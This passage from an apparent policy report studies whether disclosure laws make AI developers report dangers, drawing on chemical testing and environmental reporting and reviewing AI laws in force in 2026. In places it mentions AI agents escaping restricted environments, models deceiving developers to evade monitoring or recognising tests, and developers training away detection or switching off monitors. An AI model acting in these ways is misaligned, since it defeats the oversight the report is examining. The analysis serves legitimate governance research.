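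The most revealing evidence would come from comparing the tests developers run before and after a law requires them to report certain dangers. Suppose they run 20 tests per model for those dangers and 20 for ordinary faults that they won't have to report. After the law takes effect, they run 12 tests for the dangers and 18 for the ordinary faults. A rush to release or a smaller budget should affect both kinds about equally, so it could account for a fall of two in each. The other six missing tests for dangers would point to avoidance. The new reporting laws in California and the European Union make this comparison possible, provided somebody can see which tests developers ran. Published system cards aren't enough, because they may omit tests that a developer ran.

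Documents and interviews would help establish why a firm didn't run a particular test. An evaluator inside the company could ask who proposed the test, who turned it down and why. A lawyer's advice to drop a test because the result would have to be reported would be strong evidence of avoidance. Even written reasons may leave doubt, as with the asbestos committee's vote, because people can have several motives at once and record the respectable ones first.

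### What happened when governments stepped in

Chemicals whose makers had to test them were better understood. The National Research Council's estimates from 1984 allow a rough comparison.

| Type of chemical | No toxicity information | Enough for at least a partial health assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their ingredients | 25% | 36% |
| Pesticides and their ingredients | 38% | 34% |
| Food additives | 46% | 19% |
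| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% | 16% |
| Largely unregulated chemicals | 76–82% | 10–12% |

New drugs, pesticides and food additives needed test data to be approved for sale. Cosmetic ingredients generally needed no approval, yet more was known about them than about unregulated chemicals, so testing rules can't explain the whole difference. Regulated products also had large gaps in their testing, which the Council found were mostly because firms had not done required tests, rather than because they had done them badly.

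Ordering tests one chemical at a time worked much less well. By 1989, more than a decade after the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA had received complete data for six chemicals under its testing programme and had not finished assessing any of them. A drug company that delays a required test also delays its sales, whereas a chemical maker could keep selling while the EPA built a case for an order. An AI law would probably get more tests done if it required developers to complete them before releasing a model, or before using it widely inside the company, than if it required a regulator to show first that the model might be dangerous.

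Testing by outsiders avoids the manufacturer's conflict of interest, but the American government could not do nearly enough of it. By 1987 it had run animal cancer studies on 308 of the 594 substances that its agencies had nominated, and each study took six to eight years. AI evaluators have far fewer products to examine, but they also have much less time, because a developer may replace a model within months. They also need the developer's permission to test anything unreleased. Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, companies invest in discrediting public research that suggests they are causing harm. Still, outside research moved Smith and Wakeham to ask for studies of their own.

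Courts have not reliably protected companies that test their products. Only some American states give a manufacturer a "state-of-the-art" defence, under which it isn't liable for a danger that the best available science could not have revealed. New Jersey's supreme court allowed the defence in a drug case in 1984 but rejected it in an asbestos case two years later. A company can't know in advance where victims will sue, or whether a jury will decide that its research fell slightly short. If it did fall short, the victims can use any bad results against the company.

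Ezell and Bucknall include wider legal privileges among their seven policy options, along with protection for whistleblowers and others who report risks. But even complete protection may not persuade a firm to test. Suppose the chemical maker in the earlier example owed nothing for harm it had tested for and reported. It would earn $77 million after paying for the test, but could expect $77.5 million if it didn't test, because not testing already cost it almost nothing. It could also keep selling a product it knew was harmful. Such protection needs to come with a duty to warn people or fix the problem, and some penalty for companies that don't test.

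The other options are better scientific oversight, changes to liability rules, moving risk assessment outside the firm, limits on confidentiality, and compulsory experiments. Compulsory experiments address avoided testing most directly, but the regulator must know which experiment to demand. Changing the liability rules leaves that choice to the company. If the victims of an untested chemical also had a 60% chance of winning, the maker in the example would gain $19 million by testing. A court that presumed harm so readily would sometimes make a company pay for cancers that its product did not cause.

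Several legal scholars have proposed penalties for companies that fail to test. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* would treat the failure as a public nuisance, so a court could order tests before anyone had proved an injury. Alexandra Lahav has proposed a "knowledge remedy", which would let courts make companies pay for missing research. Neither proposal has a record of results to judge it by. *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal*, published by Schachtman Law, objects that Lahav extends the idea to medicines, which already face extensive testing rules, and that one study of a population rarely settles what caused a disease. The second objection would also apply to AI. A court could order a developer to run a sabotage test, but if the model passed, the judge would still have to decide whether one test was enough.

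## What environmental and sustainability reporting achieved

Since the late 1980s, some governments have made companies publish figures on what they release, and many companies also publish environmental reports that no law requires. A factory can know how much of a chemical it releases without knowing what the chemical does to people nearby. Mandatory and voluntary reports together are the longest trial so far of disclosure about harm to third parties, such as people who breathe a power station's smoke but aren't its customers. They have also produced a good deal of greenwashing, reporting that makes a firm's environmental conduct look better than it is.

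### Who reports more

If firms publish good news and withhold bad news, the cleanest firms should publish the most. Legitimacy theory predicts the reverse, because a company with a poor record faces angry neighbours and the threat of new laws, and so publishes more about the environment to defend its reputation.

*Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Clarkson, Li and colleagues, 2008) scored only the voluntary disclosures of 191 American firms in the five most polluting industries, and found that firms with better environmental records disclosed more. *The role of environmental disclosures as tools of legitimacy* (Cho and Patten, 2007) had found the opposite in companies' financial reports, where firms with worse records disclosed more. *Environmental reporting on the internet by America's Toxic 100* (Cho and Roberts, 2010) looked at the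 websites of some of the country's worst toxic polluters, and found that even among these firms, the worse performers had more extensive environmental pages.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. A firm can write ten pages about how much it values rivers, or publish one table showing how many tonnes of each pollutant it put into them. *The relationship between sustainability performance and sustainability disclosure* tries to reconcile the two theories by arguing that good performers publish precise information that others would struggle to match, while poor performers publish vaguer material that hides how badly they are doing. Clarkson and colleagues also admitted that some patterns in their data looked like attempts to win legitimacy.

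More recent studies found similar results. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) used language models to read the reports of 828 US-listed companies, and found that larger and higher-emitting firms announced more commitments, but not always with matching numerical targets. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (Kim and Cheng, 2024) found that firms with poor records also consider whether a topic matters financially, which helps them meet demands for disclosure without alarming investors. The length of a report is therefore a poor guide to a firm's conduct, and the length of a system card probably is too.

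### How the threat of exposure can silence a firm

*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) presents the first economic model of greenwashing, which it defines more narrowly than most people do, as publishing good environmental news while withholding bad news. One of its examples is Royal Caribbean, which advertised its advanced wastewater treatment but had installed it on only 3 of its 26 cruise ships. Those three sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

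In the model, an activist group investigates any firm that reports good news without giving a full account. If it finds that the firm hid something, it starts a campaign that costs the firm money. The group punishes firms for hypocrisy rather than for pollution. Lyon and Maxwell thought real activists behaved this way. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, campaigners gave BP a mock award for its "Beyond Petroleum" advertising, while Exxon, which openly doubted climate change, attracted less of their attention.

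Suppose a firm has two projects. Each adds 100 to the firm's market value if it turns out clean and nothing if it turns out dirty. The manager has an even chance of already knowing each project's outcome, and he can withhold what he knows but can't fake it. Suppose he knows that one project is clean and the other is dirty. If nobody investigates, he does best by publishing only the clean result, because investors will think he may not know the other outcome yet.

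Now suppose a firm that hides the dirty result would lose 40 on average from an investigation. The manager's decision then depends on the firm's reputation.

| Chance that a project is clean, as investors see it | Firm's value if it publishes both results | If it publishes only the clean one, after the expected penalty | If it publishes neither | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 22 | Publish both |
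| 60% | 100 | 103 | 86 | Publish only the clean one |
| 90% | 100 | 150 | 155 | Publish neither |

Investors already expect the worst of the firm in the first row. Hiding the dirty project would raise its value by only 20 and risk a penalty of 40, so it may as well disclose it. If the firm in the last row says nothing, investors mostly assume that its manager doesn't know the results yet, and they value it at 155. Publishing both results would lower that to 100, and publishing only the clean one would invite an investigation. The manager therefore publishes neither, even though the clean result is true and favourable.

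In this model, stronger pressure from activists always reduces greenwashing, but it makes some firms with good reputations "clam up". The model also implies no simple relationship between how clean a firm is and how much it publishes, which may be another reason researchers disagree.

The evidence is better for firms with bad reputations than for clean ones. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, the other big oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to the environment in their annual reports. Lyon and Maxwell also cite work by Reid and Toffel, who found that shareholder pressure made firms in polluting industries more likely than others to disclose their carbon emissions to a group of institutional investors. Lyon and Maxwell's evidence that clean firms go quiet comes mostly from interviews in which managers said they avoided promoting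 their good deeds for fear of seeming self-serving.

A firm that is known to measure its own pollution finds it harder to appear ignorant of its results. If the expected penalty were 100, so that greenwashing was never profitable, the firm in the last row would stay silent if investors thought the chance that it knew its results was below 89%, and would publish both results if they thought it was higher. But the manager in the model has no reason to install a measuring system, because it would only make his silence look worse. Lyon and Maxwell cite research by Delmas in which many American firms avoided a standard environmental management system to limit public access to what it would record. They conclude that governments may have to push firms to measure.

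An AI developer with a reputation for caution could respond to critics like the cleaner firm. If journalists attack every system card that omits something but ignore companies that publish no card, the cautious developer has a reason to publish less. A mandatory testing schedule would weaken that reason, since readers would know the developer had results.

### A register that let companies choose

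A 1992 US law created a voluntary register of greenhouse gas reductions, which was a good test of letting firms choose what to report. According to the Federal Register's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006), participants could decide which gases to include and whether to report their total emissions or just a single project that had reduced emissions. By the 2004 reporting year, 417 organisations had taken part.

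Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the emissions reductions that electric utilities reported to the register with their actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas utilities that didn't take part cut theirs. In an earlier version of the research, described in the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), the two researchers checked eight years of reports against the detailed fuel-use data that utilities had to give a federal energy regulator. They found that 323 of the 550 reports (59%) came from companies whose emissions had gone up.

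Companies could do all this without reporting anything false. Suppose a utility refitted an old boiler, which cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 200,000 tonnes a year, and opened a new coal unit, which added a million. It could report the boiler as a project and leave out the coal unit. The register would then show a cut of 200,000 tonnes in a year when the utility's emissions rose by 800,000. Companies could also measure their cuts against any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or a hypothetical level that emissions would otherwise have reached.

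The register didn't necessarily make anyone pollute more. Participants tended to be large firms, and the earlier version found that they faced growing demand, so their emissions would probably have risen anyway. Kim and Lyon found that taking part had no significant effect on how a firm's carbon intensity changed over time. They also found that pressure from environmental groups made firms less likely to participate, and suggested that the groups saw the programme as greenwash. (The earlier version had reported that participants were more likely to be in states with many members of such groups.)

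In 2006, the Department of Energy changed the rules so that participants had to report emissions reductions for the whole company. It later proposed to scrap its requirements for reporting, certification and independent verification. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, welcomed the proposal in *CEI comments on repealing DOE’s 1605(b) Regulations* and regarded the rules as preparation for a carbon trading scheme.

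### Measuring what companies leave out

Kim and Lyon caught the utilities by comparing their reports with a second set of figures. No second set exists for most companies, so other researchers have looked for omissions in the reports themselves.

Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured how selectively 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries disclosed their environmental damage between 2004 and 2007. They took the share of its relevant pollutants and resources that each company published figures for, and subtracted the share of its total environmental damage that those figures covered. In their example, a railway publishes figures for 22 of its 27 pollutants, or 81%, but the five it leaves out account for 49% of the damage. The published figures therefore cover 51% of the damage, and the railway's score is 0.81 − 0.51, or 0.30.

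Companies that did more damage were less selective. A one-standard-deviation increase in damage was associated with a selectivity score about 0.10 lower, nearly half of the typical variation between companies. The pattern was stronger in countries with more environmental groups and in those with more political freedom. A likely explanation is that the biggest polluters expected somebody to check, as the firm with the bad reputation does in Lyon and Maxwell's model.

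On average, these companies did not hide their worst damage. The predicted score was −0.05 for firms listed only at home and −0.11 for those also listed abroad. A negative score means the published figures covered a larger share of the damage than of the pollutants. For example, a cement maker that reported only its greenhouse gases would score well below zero, because those gases do most of its damage. A company that published nothing scored zero, so the measure can detect misleading reports but not a failure to report. The damage figures were estimated mainly from each company's sales in each industry, so they may not distinguish a clean cement maker from a dirty one.

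Bingler, Kraus and Leippold (2022), in *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, tested whether companies kept a promise to report on climate risk. In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which advised companies on what to tell investors, recommended reporting under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. More than 2,000 companies and associations endorsed its advice. Bingler and colleagues trained a language model, ClimateBERT, on more than 17,000 sentences that people had labelled, and used it to analyse six years of annual reports from over 800 supporters.

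The amount of information these companies disclosed rose by only about 1.9 percentage points between the launch of the recommendations and 2020. The task force's estimate, which also included companies that hadn't endorsed its advice, was 6 points. Most of the increase came under governance and risk management, where a company can describe its committees and procedures. Outside energy and utilities, companies said very little about strategy or about metrics and targets, which investors need most to judge how exposed a company is.

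In France, where a law had required large financial institutions to report on climate risk since 2016, companies disclosed much more than companies elsewhere, including under the two neglected headings. Bingler and colleagues took this as support for compulsory reporting. The comparison is suggestive, but French companies may differ from others for reasons unrelated to the law. Comparing supporters before and after they endorsed the advice also doesn't show how much they would have disclosed without endorsing it.

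*How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives* (Leippold, Bingler and colleagues, 2022), by the same group, measured the vagueness of climate commitments in 14,584 annual reports published between 2010 and 2020. It found that emissions grew faster at companies with vaguer commitments. In a summary for PRI, a network of investors, the group reported that endorsing the task force's advice led to more cheap talk, while being targeted by Climate Action 100+, through which large shareholders press individual companies about their emissions, led to less. General promises seem to have meant little until investors followed up on them, and the same might be true of AI companies' safety frameworks.

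### What compulsory reporting changed

After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Every year, factories above a certain size have to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in about a decade. This made the inventory a widely admired disclosure law, but actual releases fell by less than reported releases did.

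Factories had to report a chemical only if they manufactured or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds of it in other ways. Suppose a plant uses 10,100 pounds of a solvent one year and releases 3,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, releases 2,940, and no longer has to report. The inventory shows a fall of 3,000 pounds, although actual releases fell by only 60. In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) estimated from Massachusetts data that these thresholds could account for as much as 40% of the decline in reported releases there.

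The factories also report these figures themselves. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors and found that large drops in reported emissions did not always coincide with similar drops in the monitors' readings. They also checked first digits against Benford's law, a pattern in many sets of real measurements where about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. If the monitors' readings for a chemical follow that pattern and the factories' reports don't, some factories may have guessed or made up their numbers.

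Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. Reporters from ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, went to investigate a hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland that appeared in the EPA's data but turned out not to exist. The data had been public on the agency's website, and nobody had corrected the error.

Still, people responded to the inventory. In 2000 the EPA published figures for several additional industries, including coal- and oil-burning power stations. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland (2018) examined millions of property sales and found that house prices near the newly listed plants fell immediately. Earlier research had found no such reaction. The pollution affected the value of homes these people owned or wanted to buy, whether or not they were the plants' customers.

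Drinking water reports give clearer evidence that publication changes conduct. A 1996 American law required water suppliers to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and broken rules, and suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), by Bennear and Sheila Olmstead, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Those required to mail reports reduced total violations by 30–44% and the more serious health violations by 40–57%. Suppliers arrange much of their own sampling, so some may have learned to sample when results would look better, but the state had been recording violations before the mailings began. Most households can't switch water supplier, so the pressure must have come from complaints, local politics or embarrassment rather than lost sales.

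In 2013, Britain began requiring listed companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared the affected companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their profit margins. The emissions data came from sites in the EU's carbon trading system and had been checked by outside verifiers both before and after the new rule, so a change in how companies filled in their reports can't explain the result. However, companies could have moved production to sites outside the system.

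The emissions figures were already public, site by site, before 2013. The new rule seems to have made a difference just by making each company add up its emissions and print the total in a document that its directors approve and its shareholders read.

American evidence on greenhouse gases is similar. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) found that power plants required to report under a federal programme for large emitters cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by about 7%. But companies that owned both reporting and exempt plants moved some of their emissions to the exempt ones. *Mandatory Information Disclosure Policies* (Delmas, Montes-Sancho and Shimshack) found that electricity companies burned less fossil fuel on average after they had to tell customers which fuels they used, though the response depended on their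 customers and the fuels they had started with.

| Compulsory report | Main change | Could researchers check it against other records? | How much was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases, US | Reported releases down by nearly half | Only in places, with air monitors | Some of it; thresholds and errors account for part |
| Letters to water customers, Massachusetts | 30–44% fewer violations | Yes, state records from before the letters | Probably most of it |
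| Carbon in annual reports, UK | Emissions down about 8% | Yes, verified site data | Real at those sites |
| Greenhouse gas reporting, US power plants | Emission rates down about 7% | Yes, data that also covered exempt plants | Real at reporting plants, but partly moved elsewhere |

The largest reduction in the table, about half for the toxic inventory, is the least trustworthy. The inventory had no natural comparison group because nearly all large factories in the covered industries started reporting at once, and other pollution laws were becoming stricter during the same years. Where researchers had good independent emissions data and a comparison group, they found reductions of 7 or 8%, which are worthwhile but much smaller.

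### Europe's retreat

The European Union went further than any other government, then partly scaled back its rules. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, was meant to require about 50,000 companies to report both how environmental and social problems might hurt their business and how their business hurt people and the environment, even if that harm never cost investors anything. The second requirement is part of the directive's concept of "double materiality", and an investor-based rule like Strauss and O'Reilly's lacks it.

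In February 2025 the European Commission proposed an "omnibus" package of simplifications. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, described the process as a partial dismantling that started before most covered companies had published a report. Legislators first gave companies that hadn't begun reporting two more years. In December 2025 they agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover, and the change became law in early 2026. The largest companies still have to report on their effects on outsiders, but most of the original 50,000 do not.

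As a result, nobody can yet say what the directive would have achieved at its original scope. Researchers have only a few years of reports from the biggest companies, many of which were already reporting voluntarily. The retreat does suggest that political support was hard to sustain because the costs of reporting fell on companies that could measure them and complain, while the benefits were spread over people who mostly hadn't heard of the directive.

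### How far AI is comparable

Everybody measures carbon dioxide in tonnes, and a tonne does the same harm whichever power station emits it. AI developers, however, mostly design their own tests, so if a rule required them to publish sandbox-escape rates, for example, readers couldn't add up or compare the numbers.

Pollution also leaves traces that the polluter doesn't control. Utilities had to report the fuel they bought to a separate regulator, and the EPA's monitors sample the air outside the factory fence. Every convincing study of greenwashing or real reductions in pollution used a second record of this kind. An AI model that has only been used inside the company may have no second record except what embedded evaluators see.

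Power stations run for decades, so researchers could compare the same plant before and after a rule. AI developers replace their models within months and change their tests as models become too capable for them. If a developer reports that deception fell from 4% to 2% between one model and the next, the new model could be more honest, the test could be easier, or the model could have recognised that it was being tested. The utilities Kim and Lyon studied gained by choosing a convenient baseline year, but an AI developer may not have a fair baseline even if it wants one.

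Scientists also know roughly what pollution does. Trucost, the firm whose data Marquis and colleagues used, valued the damage from a tonne of greenhouse gas at $31, which made it possible to calculate that a railway had left half of its damage undisclosed. Nobody has a comparable price for a higher score on a virology test, so a reader who counts the tests missing from a system card still can't tell how much of the danger they represent.

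A utility embarrassed by its reported emissions can burn gas instead of coal, but an AI developer embarrassed by a report that its model deceives people may not know how to fix the problem. The developer might delay the release, or it might train the model until the test stops detecting the deception. Publishing the details of a failed safeguard can also help people commit crimes, which emissions data rarely does.

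AI is easier to oversee in one respect, because there are so few leading developers that a regulator or an evaluator could get to know each of them well. The EPA had to collect forms from thousands of factories.

We can therefore learn almost nothing from the 7% and 8% reductions about how much safer a disclosure law would make AI. But the way companies respond to a rule's design applies to AI developers too, because it depends on their incentives and not on what they are measuring. If developers may choose which models to report on, they can do what the utilities did with their boilers, so a rule should cover every model a company uses, including those it uses only internally. If small models are exempt, some risky work will probably move to them. The British result suggests that it matters where information is published. A summary that a developer's directors have to approve may have more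 effect than the same facts scattered over several long system cards.

Some AI safety information has natural units. A developer could report how many times its agents broke out of a restricted environment in real use, how many hours the agents worked, and what share of that work its monitors covered. Governments could require these figures on the same basis every quarter, long before experts agree on how to test for deception.

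Even these counts would need an outside check. Two developers might each have 100 agent escapes in a quarter. If the first monitors 90% of its agents' work and the second monitors 20%, they might report 90 and 20 escapes. The careless developer would then look four and a half times safer, and the careful one could improve its figures by switching off some monitors. If an outside evaluator confirmed the share of work monitored, readers could divide each count by that share and estimate about 100 escapes for both developers.

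## What AI disclosure laws require and which conditions they change

California's AI safety law requires developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. It doesn't require them to report a uniform measure, such as a count of agent escapes. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union also requires tests, but most of the results go to officials rather than the public. The US federal government has no general rule.

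### The rules in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also occur in one of the ways the law lists, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision or escaping control.

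A large developer must publish its safety framework. If it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results, and how involved outside evaluators were. It can include all this in a system card.

Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert the relevant authority within 24 hours if lives are in danger. The state's public records law doesn't cover these reports. From 2027, the office will give legislators a yearly incident summary that omits company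 names.

Most alarming test results don't count as incidents. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Losing control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed as a result. Nobody reported injuries from the breach at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably have depended on whether the models had deceived OpenAI.

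The original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter than the amended law. It required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill was not specific enough and agreed on changes with the legislature. The amendments she signed in March 2026 align the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), omits the requirement to keep such records.

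New York still goes further than California in some respects. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write additional reporting rules. Large developers must pay the office's running costs.

Illinois will also require large developers to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits will begin in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

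The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign, sets out these duties in more detail. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries only where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risks.

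No US federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet done concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important. Every state requires companies to tell people about certain leaks of their personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for misrepresenting its safety. A developer that finds its model lying to testers may fall outside all of these rules. In October 2026 companies were starting to adopt a safety framework from President Trump, but Duball describes it as self-regulatory in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

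| | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties cover | Models above 10^26 calculations, from developers with revenue over $500 million | The same | Models above 10^25 calculations |
| The public sees | Safety framework; summary of risk results at each release | The same | Summary of training data; some safety summaries under the code |
| Only officials see | Incidents; risks from internal use | The same | Full frameworks and model reports; serious incidents |
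| Who checks | Attorney general, with no routine inspections | New state office; attorney general | AI Office, which can demand documents and test a model itself |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Making developers keep their own promises

A legal duty to follow a published framework raises p, the chance that a developer has a particular result, as a voluntary promise to test does. For example, in May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires and promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas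 Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project points out that the older policy has no category for loss of control. No court has ruled on the dispute. But without the May framework, nobody outside OpenAI could have known that a loss-of-control rating was missing. The public still can't tell whether OpenAI assessed the danger and withheld the rating or never assigned one.

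A developer can keep its promise to test its models and still use a weak test. According to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025), SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. Suppose half of 100 models are dangerous, and developers promise in their frameworks to run a test that every safe model and four in five dangerous ones would pass. If every developer runs the test and publishes the result, 50 safe models and 40 dangerous ones pass, so a pass raises the chance that a model is safe from 50% to only 56%. With a harder test that only one in ten dangerous models could pass, 55 models would pass and 91% of them would be safe. In both cases outsiders know that every developer ran the test, but they learn much less about the models from the weaker one.

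SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one company commits to a named sabotage test before every launch, and another commits to "appropriate evaluations". If both skip the sabotage test, only the first has clearly broken the law. Companies that published detailed frameworks before the law passed can't quietly weaken them, because they must now publish and justify important changes, but a new company can be vague from the start. New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", and another bill there would have officials set minimum standards for frameworks. That bill was in committee in May 2026, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026).

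The unraveling argument also depends on disclosures being truthful and on readers knowing when something is withheld, and other provisions of SB 53 affect both. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a developer a reason not to lie. The ban doesn't apply to statements made reasonably and in good faith, so it works better against an invented test score than against an optimistic judgement that a risk is "low". A developer may cut trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it cut and why, and it must keep the full text for five years. Readers then know that something is missing, and investigators can later compare the two versions.

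| Duty | Makes evidence easier to check | Lowers the cost of disclosure | Shows whether a test took place | Compels testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | No | No | Only if somebody can see that the promised result is missing | Only the tests the developer promised |
| Publish results at release | A little, if the summary describes the method | Slightly, by allowing cuts | For tests under the framework | No |
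| Report internal risks confidentially | No | Yes, rivals and customers don't see the report | To officials | No |
| Yearly audit, in Illinois | Yes, for the auditor | No | Yes, to the auditor | Only the tests the developer promised |
| Evaluate risky models, in the EU | Partly, because officials can run their own tests | Yes, most of the evidence stays with officials | To officials | Yes |

California's duty to report internal risks has a gap, because a developer must summarise "any assessment" it has made, and one that has made none has nothing to send. The developer's framework must also describe how it assesses internal risks, so the Office of Emergency Services can compare the framework with the quarterly summaries and notice if a report on an internal model is missing. The public can't make this comparison because it never sees the summaries.

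### Catching a developer that keeps quiet

SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. A developer can't stop them from telling the attorney general about a serious danger, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

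The fines can be small compared with what a developer might gain by hiding a result. Suppose a bad result would delay a launch and cost the company $200 million. If it hides the result and gets caught, it loses the $200 million anyway and also pays a fine. With a fine of $1 million, hiding the result pays unless the company thinks its chance of being caught is above 99.5%. Under the European maximum, a company with a turnover of $40 billion could owe $1.2 billion, so a 15% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. The calculation leaves out lawsuits and embarrassment, which probably deter a large company more than California's fine does.

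Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, examined whether a regulator does better by catching more firms or by fining them more. In their model, the disclosure rule applies only to bad news, as incident reporting rules do, and investors can't be sure which firms have any news. A firm hiding worse news is more likely to be caught, and a basic fine equals the amount by which its silence misled investors.

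Suppose developers must publish any safety score below 30, and a developer that hides a score of 0 has a 60% chance of being caught. Only developers scoring below 5 obey. If every developer's chance of being caught rises by half, those scoring below 13 obey. If the fine rises by half instead, only those scoring below 10 do. Better detection has a larger effect because a developer that is caught both pays the fine and loses the benefit of hiding its score.

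In the model, stronger enforcement leads some developers with decent results to stop volunteering them, because the remaining silent developers look better once the worst ones have to publish. If 75% of developers have a result, increasing detection in this example raises the lowest score anyone publishes voluntarily from about 38 to 41. Franke and Simons found that this can leave fewer firms disclosing overall, although investors' estimates become more accurate on average. For AI the tradeoff looks worthwhile, since a government has much more need to know about an AI model that scored 4 than about one that scored 40. In Franke and Simons's model, fines are never smaller than what a firm gains by hiding the truth. California's fines are smaller than that gain, so the state may need larger fines as well as better detection.

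California has so far used its general powers to investigate. At the end of September 2026, its Department of Justice subpoenaed OpenAI in its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 15 November the state sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It also calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). With a subpoena, the state can obtain documents that a company would never volunteer. But California already knew about the breach when it started investigating, and an attorney general has no such starting point when a worrying test result hurts nobody.

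The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law's basic approach. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and then checks their claims. California has yet to build much of the system for checking. Ziosi and colleagues want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state also has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports to review first.

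California passed two laws on AI auditors in September. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), one sets criteria for approving independent verification organisations. The other creates a register of auditors by 2029 and bars anyone who isn't on it from carrying out certain audits. These laws only regulate who may audit a company, while Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor.

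### Cost, box-ticking and help for attackers

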